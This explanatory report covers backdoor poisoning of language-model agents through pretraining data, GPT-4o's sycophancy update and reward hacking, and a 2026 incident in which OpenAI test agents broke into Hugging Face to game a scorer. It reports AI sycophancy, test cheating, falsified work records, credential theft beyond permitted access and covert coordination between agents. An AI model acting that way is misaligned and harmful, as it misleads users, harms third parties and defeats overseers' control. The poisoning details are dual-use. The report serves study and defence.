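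One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which some computers would already have without the attacker's help. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of prompts with the file path and 10.5 per cent of prompts with the rare characters. On average, a single try produced the command 50.9 per cent of the time with the file path and 1.8 per cent of the time with the rare characters.

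The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. The imitation conversations achieved only 3.2 per cent with the file path, against 92.7 per cent for the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but does not correct a false belief about how a computer system works.

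Here, a share of 0.1 per cent meant about 500,000 documents. In five runs with 250 documents, the finished agent never wrote the command. This is only weak evidence against the earlier finding, because the documents were about 200 tokens long, and 250 of them held roughly an eighth as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. However, 2,500 of them held slightly more text than the gibberish documents and still had little effect. With the rare characters as the trigger, the largest agent wrote the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. With the file-path trigger, two smaller agents never wrote it. Each of these 2,500-document results comes from a single run. They suggest that it takes much more poison to produce a harmful action that survives later training than to produce gibberish measured straight after pretraining.

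### Larger models and later training

Even a model with 13 billion parameters is small beside the leading models of 2026, so any claim about those models is an extrapolation. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They taught models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. Later training may remove a general preference more easily than a rule tied to a trigger.

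Whether later training removes a backdoor seems to depend on whether it covers the planted behaviour. When Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models to answer German questions in English, 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost removed it from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But that training targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer who didn't know what the attacker had planted would do only by luck. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a further round of training on clean examples of preferred answers deactivated a backdoor that had made models comply with harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse such requests, so the result is encouraging for this type of backdoor. They have less reason to train an agent against a particular download command, and the backdoor that Hu and colleagues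 planted survived three stages of clean training almost unchanged.

### Getting documents into the data

All these researchers put the poison into the data themselves. An outsider has to publish it somewhere, wait for a developer's software to collect it, and hope it passes the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted under web pages, using pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text in training sets. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 per cent of the pages. Of the comments the researchers inserted, 71.9 per cent survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13 per cent per page.

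At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. Most of these pages have no comment section. An attacker who tried only archived pages with one would need about 6,300, and automated posting tools could handle either number. The real figure could be higher, because Graf and colleagues simulated every insertion and did not test how well websites block automated comments. They also examined only one set of filters, and companies may use stricter ones. Attackers could not use advertisements instead, because the archive stores pages before their advertisements load.

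Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty was always getting material into the training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. This is a fair objection to treating 250 as a special threshold, but attackers who cannot guarantee inclusion still benefit from needing to get fewer documents into the data.

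Because researchers planted these backdoors in models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves, the experiments don't show how often attackers have poisoned products in use. Counting known cases would also be a poor guide, because a poisoned model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

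### Filtering, tracing and checking actions

A developer can try to remove poison before training, but this is difficult because an attack needs so few documents. If 250 documents are enough and a filter catches nine poisoned documents in ten, the attacker needs to get 2,500 as far as the filter. That makes the attack harder but still possible. Gibberish is fairly easy to catch. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish-type poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in ordinary language. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for training data that combines media such as pictures and text, warns that filtering can also discard legitimate examples and remove more from some sources than from others.

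Developers who trace where text came from don't have to recognise the poison. Graf and colleagues propose handling comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Developers would lose some useful writing, since people also post good answers anonymously. Tracing would do little against an attacker who writes for a trusted source or works for a contractor that supplies fine-tuning data.

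Developers can also examine a finished model by trying to reconstruct likely triggers or by looking for differences between the inner workings of clean and poisoned models. Hu and colleagues place more emphasis on checking what an agent is about to do. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue the harmful command, so the controls that limit a successful prompt injection, such as a list of approved addresses, can help here too. A model that only produces text issues no command to intercept, so its developer has to rely more on finding the poison or the backdoor itself.

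## Gaming user approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. Part of the training had rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to answers that don't help them.

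Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model exploiting quirks in the people who judge its answers, so that the answers look better without being better. This is a case of a system gaming its objective, because no adversary acted on GPT-4o and OpenAI ran the training itself.

### How the update reached users

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. The signals' relative weights determine which answers training favours. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal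 based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs ratings probably made matters worse, because users can favour answers that agree with them, and in some cases so did memory. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It gave neither the weights nor the result of removing one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

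An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can produce flattery that nobody intended. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than 37.5 per cent.

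Before a launch, OpenAI runs a model through fixed sets of test questions, asks experienced staff to chat with it, and runs an A/B test, which compares how a small number of users react to the new model with how others react to the existing one. The April update generally did well on the fixed tests, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no launch test measured it.

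OpenAI had good A/B test results but a few uneasy experts, and it launched the update because users had responded well. But the test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which were much the same as what the new reward signal had trained the model to raise. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in this test whether or not its answers were any good. The experts' impressions were harder to weigh, but the experts were judging the model by the Model Spec rather than by how pleasant it was to talk to.

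The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised that behaviour and personality problems could block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It started adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks, said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to announce even small updates. It had said little about this one because it expected users to notice little difference. In training, it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is closer to the real goal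 but takes longer to measure.

### Proxy and true reward

OpenAI's true goal was a model whose answers serve the people who ask. Flattery did not meet that goal by OpenAI's own standard, since its Model Spec already discouraged it. But people may not know for months whether an answer served them, so OpenAI trained on proxies. Researchers call the score a system trains on the "proxy reward" and the quantity its designers care about the "true reward".

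The standard early example of gaming an objective is a boat-racing agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described in 2016. Its reward came from the game's points, and it learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing. A robot hand from 2017 is closer to the ChatGPT case, because its reward came from people's judgements of whether it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Agents that write software can also cheat on the tests that score their code, and cheating learned in training can spread to other behaviour.

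Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for how a system acts in each situation. Let P(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and T(π) its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no change that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable. When the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward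 rises from 0 to 1, while the true reward falls from 2 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can use any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Nearly every proxy in practical use is therefore hackable. This doesn't tell us much about how dangerous a proxy is, because a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful change exists, even if training never comes across it.

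*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is easier to apply. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the system's behaviour before the extra training. Average speed, for instance, correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally. A system hacks the proxy if pursuing it lowers the true reward below its starting level. For GPT-4o, the natural starting point is the version users already had, and OpenAI judged the update to be worse than that version.

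### The curve of over-optimisation

These definitions don't specify how far a developer can optimize against a proxy before it does harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers who train on human preferences usually collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores new answers automatically. Checking it against people at every step would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, which served as proxies.

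They pushed the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the model itself. To express how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If a model always gives one answer that used to have a probability of 1 in 100, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d, and found that the true reward followed

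- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

where the starting model scores zero, and a and b depend on the method and the reward model. At first, a dominates and the true reward rises. Further out, the term with b takes over.

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the formula for best-of-n sampling gives a true reward of d − 0.1d². Its slope, 1 − 0.2d, is zero at d = 5, where the true reward peaks at 2.5. The proxy keeps rising, and the table assumes for simplicity that it equals d.

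| Distance d | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | −2.4 |

A developer who could see only the proxy would think the system at d = 10 was twice as good as the one at d = 5, when it is actually no better than the original. The values of a and b are chosen for easy arithmetic. The largest best-of-n test picked from 60,000 answers, which gives a distance of only about 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers.

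The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently. Best-of-n sampling loses all its gains at twice the distance of the peak, while reinforcement learning loses them at about 2.7 times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the true reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to zero when d is about 7.4. Reinforcement learning also moves a much greater distance to achieve the same effect, so values of d are not directly comparable between the two methods.

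Random error in the proxy can explain why the true reward rises less than expected, but not why it eventually falls. If the proxy is the true reward plus noise of equal variance, and both follow a bell curve, then picking high scorers selects equally for quality and noise, so the true reward still rises, half as fast as the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model will keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. The same could plausibly happen with warmth towards the user.

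Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation, and training them on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they predicted preferences little better than chance. The size of the model being trained had less effect than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. All these models are small by the standards of 2026, and Gao and colleagues warned that the pattern might not hold for systems able to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

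The experiment measured how far a reward model drifts from the judgements it has learned to predict. It left out any gap between those judgements and what people really want, and Gao and colleagues considered this omission its main limitation. The omission bears directly on GPT-4o, because a perfect predictor of thumbs-up ratings would still have rewarded flattery wherever users gave it a thumbs-up.

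### What later experiments found

Some methods train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts on the answers as a substitute for the true reward. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, and may have made it worse.

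Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter judge to test the effect of the number of comparisons, M. The best true reward that a proxy could reach grew roughly with √ln M, which rose only from about 2.5 to 3.6 as M increased 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. Their theory predicts that the safe KL divergence grows with the logarithm of M, so a developer with a thousand times more data can optimize only somewhat further. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a model against the proxy, so the rule still needs testing in full training runs.

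The true reward does not always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overstates the true reward by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the top scorer does no harm. Other proxies can do damage from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason about legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

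When accuracy reached 33 per cent, the divergence from the starting model was below 0.01, a very small change by the measure in Gao's formulas. Gao and colleagues had noted that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Limiting the distance is therefore a weak safeguard if the proxy rewards the wrong thing from the first step.

### Remedies

Using several reward signals makes it harder for one flaw to dominate, since an answer that exploits one signal may score badly on another. But GPT-4o already had several, and the problem arose when OpenAI added another. A weighted sum of proxies is still a proxy, and its weights can be wrong. Developers can also combine several reward models trained for the same purpose. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-optimisation, including a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which concluded that it does not eliminate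 the problem. Over-optimisation can persist because combining reward models does not correct mistakes they all share.

Early stopping means ending training near the peak of the true reward. Many developers instead subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao's experiments, this penalty had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, though the researchers thought the result might depend on their settings. Both methods require a developer to know roughly where the peak is, and they can't tell that from the proxy. Gao and colleagues could plot the true reward because they had built the judge themselves, but OpenAI had no such curve for the interests of ChatGPT's users.

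A developer can also stop partway, collect new human judgements of the model's current answers, and train a fresh reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k equal rounds would add b × d × ln k to the final true reward, if a and b stayed the same throughout. Each doubling of the number of rounds would then add the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. New judgements correct a reward model that has misread people's preferences, but they would not have corrected the thumbs ratings, because people who enjoy flattery will go on approving of it.

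The remaining option is to measure the real goal separately, with tests that do not rely on user approval. A sycophancy test can set up a conversation where the right answer is known and check whether the model abandons it under pressure. Such a test would have given OpenAI a score to weigh against its favourable A/B results.

### Flattery in the models of 2026

Current models still often fail such tests. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who sends five messages pressing for a particular answer. In one example, the user pleads anxiety about a performance review to justify manipulating data. Another model judged the conversations. Across 390 scenarios, the share with at least some sycophancy ranged from 26.2 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 per cent. About a third of the failures were severe.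 Nearly all of them came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most.

Models give in to a mistaken user more often as a conversation gets longer. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated user who holds a mistaken belief and argues for it for up to 25 turns. A model fails only if it asserts the mistake as a general truth. When the belief was a false fact, GPT-5.6 Terra had failed in 25 per cent of conversations by turn 5 and 65 per cent by turn 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed in 51 per cent by turn 5 and 97 per cent by turn 25. These figures include a few cases where the first answer was already wrong. When the belief was a stereotype, the failure rates by turn 25 were lower, at 20 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 62 per cent for Gemini.

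Most of these failures occur even though the model has the correct information. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Where Tang and colleagues could read this reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the turns they examined in which a model gave way. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, after its reasoning had identified this as a lie. Teaching such a model more facts would probably not help much, because its answer contradicts a fact it already has.

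Neither test measures how often people meet flattery in everyday use. Few users argue one point for 25 turns, and Pulipaka and colleagues built two candidates for each scenario and, if a reference model had failed either, kept one it had failed. The tests also cannot show how much better current models are than the April 2025 version, because OpenAI had withdrawn that version long before the tests.

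Changing a model's instructions can reduce sycophancy quickly, as OpenAI tried to do that Sunday night. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent. The replies also became colder. In a separate set of 110 conversations, Gemini's rate of ignoring or misrepresenting users' feelings, or overriding their choices, rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. A test that measured only sycophancy would have missed this. A third set of instructions, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, cut Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9 per cent without making it colder, but the researchers had tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules.

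Training may be harder to correct than instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues note that nobody has established a fix for sycophancy at the training stage, and that even carefully filtered data can produce it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) presents evidence that some of it comes from the training that follows pretraining. Parikh asked models to confirm choices between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat, and tested saved copies from successive stages of four openly documented training processes. In all four, the training after pretraining made models more likely to agree with a user's stated preference. In OLMo 3.1 32B, stating a preference raised agreement by 19 percentage points before training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and by 42 points afterward.

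Parikh's main experiment, on 106 models, suggests that a sycophancy test can itself become a poor proxy. Many newer models agreed less often when the user said "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked neutrally whether Luna was better. Judged by that wording alone, they no longer seem sycophantic. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the first wording lowered agreement by 28 points and the second raised it by 48. Parikh does not know why newer models resist the "right?", but if developers had trained against questions of that form, a test that always used it would miss the remaining sycophancy. He recommends new wordings for each generation of models. Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers not to use their test as a training target, because a model trained on it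 would learn to satisfy the judge's reading of ten rules.

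## Gaming a test: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, without being told to. Many of the agents had tasks that they probably could not complete honestly. About 700 agents joined the intrusion to look for something that would help them pass the test.

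Most of what the public knows comes from two documents of August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports the findings of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their text.

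### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI uses the test, called ExploitGym, to find out how well a model can attack software and what safeguards it will need before release. In each of the 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must turn that flaw into a working attack. To prove the attack worked, it must retrieve a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data that the program protects. Under the instructions, an attack by any other route counts as a failure. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that block such work in its products. It also let some agents reason for far longer than customers can.

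Some flaws cannot be turned into an attack, for example because they affect only data that the program then throws away. It is hard to tell in advance which flaws these are, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 tasks, or 22 per cent, though this does not prove that all of them are impossible. Some of the other 700 tasks may also be impossible, because OpenAI's version of the test checked whether a flag was correct and not how the agent had obtained it.

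Most of the trouble came from the 198 unsolved tasks. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Time probably played a part too. OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the discussions, and an agent that cannot finish its task has a reason to use its whole allowance.

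### How the agents came to work together

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment. On 8 July, soon after OpenAI started tens of thousands of runs, some agents began leaving messages for one another, and others got access to the internet. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

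The research model's training had also accidentally rewarded cheating. One task asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that cheating and attempts to get into off-limits parts of the environment had both become more common during the runs that led to the model. Broken training tasks contributed to this. In May, for instance, an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note asking other agents to supply it.

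OpenAI had several earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run were exchanging messages, but the staff on duty advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity disabled an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the people in charge of incident response had not understood how important the messages were. Months earlier, two employees had also emailed OpenAI's leadership to warn that its monitoring of new models during tests was inadequate, according to Financiarul, a Romanian news site relaying a Fortune article of 16 October.

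### The intrusion

Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers and told the others. The investigators counted 533 agents that had by then been in contact with the group for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them soon joined in. Over the next two days, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also took credentials for other services, including the company's internal messaging. One agent submitted a change to Hugging Face's own code, but the change never reached the product.

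Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and had by then reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own systems only on 19 July. It connected this with the intrusion the next day, when it found credentials that Hugging Face had already recorded as stolen.

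The damage to customers seems to have been small. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hugging Face said the only customer assets the agents had accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, stored in five datasets. Its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But the agents had gained enough access to do much more harm. One held a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines. In its written reasoning, the agent rejected this as too great an ethical risk, but it went on using other stolen credentials.

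### Answers, or the scorer

An agent's "motive" here means the purpose stated in its written reasoning, which may not fully explain what the agent does.

According to OpenAI's report, the agents looked for solutions online instead of working them out. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July and suggested that the agents may not have regarded this as cheating. ZeroPath, a security company, quotes Hugging Face as concluding that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. That conclusion is probably right, but it does not establish what the agents expected to find.

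Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked. By then the agents had already found a way to produce the correct flag for any task, which Greenblatt says took them less than four hours. But they had also read the research paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. To pass, they needed enough detail about the scorer to make a forbidden solution look like a permitted one. Cotra also said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents went on coordinating after they had found the answers.

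OpenAI never ran the check that the agents were trying to bypass, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

To compare the two motives, the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 of OpenAI's agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 showed interest in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. The two motives also overlap, because a record of another agent's attempt might contain an answer and show how the attempt was scored.

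The order of events supports METR's reading better than these percentages do. Agents that already had a flag did not need to steal one, and many had concluded that their task was impossible. OpenAI's explanation still fits a substantial minority, and it fits the earliest steps, since the search for Hugging Face credentials began as a way for one agent to open a restricted dataset of attempts at a similar test.

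Wijk and colleagues found that many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, which contradicts Fortune's suggestion that the agents did not see their actions as cheating. One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part, but such doubts very rarely changed what an agent did. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed interest in falsifying the record of their own work, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small falsified passages, apparently all tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

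These findings depend heavily on AI analysis. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read most of the roughly 1,300 records, many of which were very long. They found that it made errors and uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them, although they saw no sign of this.

### When getting caught costs nothing

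Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors looked at how OpenAI had scored the test. According to Financiarul, they found that an agent that could not solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this scoring was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

The argument can be put as a sum. Suppose that a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, that honest success is impossible, and that cheating succeeds one time in ten. Cheating then earns 0.1 on average, while honesty earns nothing. Now suppose that every unsuccessful cheat is caught and costs a penalty c. If cheating succeeds with probability p, its average return is

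p − (1 − p)c,

which falls below zero once c is greater than p / (1 − p). For p = 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The required penalty grows quickly as cheating gets easier.

| Chance that cheating succeeds | Penalty needed to make it a losing bet |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than 0.01 |
| 10% | more than 0.11 |
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 90% | more than 9 |

A real scorer would also miss some of the failed attempts. If, of ten attempts, one succeeds, three are caught and six fail undetected, the penalty has to exceed 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33.

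The agents' reasoning gives Knox some support. Agents that had already seen the flag for their task expected to be disqualified, and other agents told them that they therefore had nothing to lose by joining risky experiments. One of them, which still had a very large allowance, calculated that its prospects were already near zero and concluded that sacrificing them was "rational". With a penalty below zero, these agents would still have had something to lose.

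But the sum leaves out the harm done to Hugging Face, so it counts a cheat that damages another company the same as one that damages nobody. It also treats each agent as working for its own score, when many worked for the group. And OpenAI was testing these agents, not training them, so the marking could have influenced them only through their reasoning about it.

Penalties can also backfire, because a penalty for getting caught makes concealment more valuable. When these agents expected a check, they studied how to defeat it. A scorer may also penalize honest work by misclassifying it as cheating. OpenAI says the boundary between the two is hard to draw in training because developers often want agents to find shortcuts.

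Another option is to reward honesty directly. In the example, giving an agent more than 0.1 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would give reporting a higher expected reward than cheating, even if the scorer never caught anyone. But OpenAI does not know for certain which tasks are impossible. If it gave credit for every such report, agents could earn it by giving up on tasks that were merely hard.

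### What the number of agents added

An unlikely discovery becomes likely when many agents are at work. Suppose each agent has one chance in a thousand of finding a way out of its environment. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1200</sup>, or about 70 per cent. If the agents can communicate, one that succeeds can tell the others how to get out, whereas isolated agents would each have to find a way themselves.

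Communication also let the agents divide up the work. One agent sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results only other agents could use. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the results, however long it ran. They are less sure how much cooperation helped overall. During the period they studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and some joint projects may have been a distraction.

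David Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes five ways in which interacting systems can fail. In accidental steering, several systems each alter a shared situation, with a combined effect that at least one of them did not account for. In a coordination failure, systems with compatible goals interfere with each other. In the other three, an opponent exploits a system's objective, feeds the system false or selective information, or takes control of part of it.

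Coordination failures were common in July. One agent asked everyone to leave a shared file alone, then found that another agent had changed it. Another announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Accidental steering describes how the group began. The agent that started the main exchange had asked for ideas about a single impossible task, and within three days hundreds of agents were attacking a company. There was no opponent in Manheim's sense, but agents pressed others to give up their own tasks for the good of the group, which had much the same effect as taking control of them.

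None of the five quite covers the most damaging part of the incident, in which agents cooperated well towards a shared aim that was itself the problem. OpenAI's safeguards assumed that each run was separate, so the communication between agents also counts as an unmodelled influence. A scoring rule that made cheating worthwhile can explain why one agent would look for a way round its task, but not how one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others within hours.

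### Keeping agents inside a test

OpenAI says it has since tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended the automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm from the monitor is false. According to OpenAI, this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI is judging its new system against an incident it has already studied. No independent reviewer has checked the claim, and Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's remedies.

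In early experiments, OpenAI also ran the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product. Agents' tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than one per cent of its previous level. If that result holds, OpenAI could tell agents to stay within bounds in future tests and still leave off the filters that would stop them attempting the tasks.

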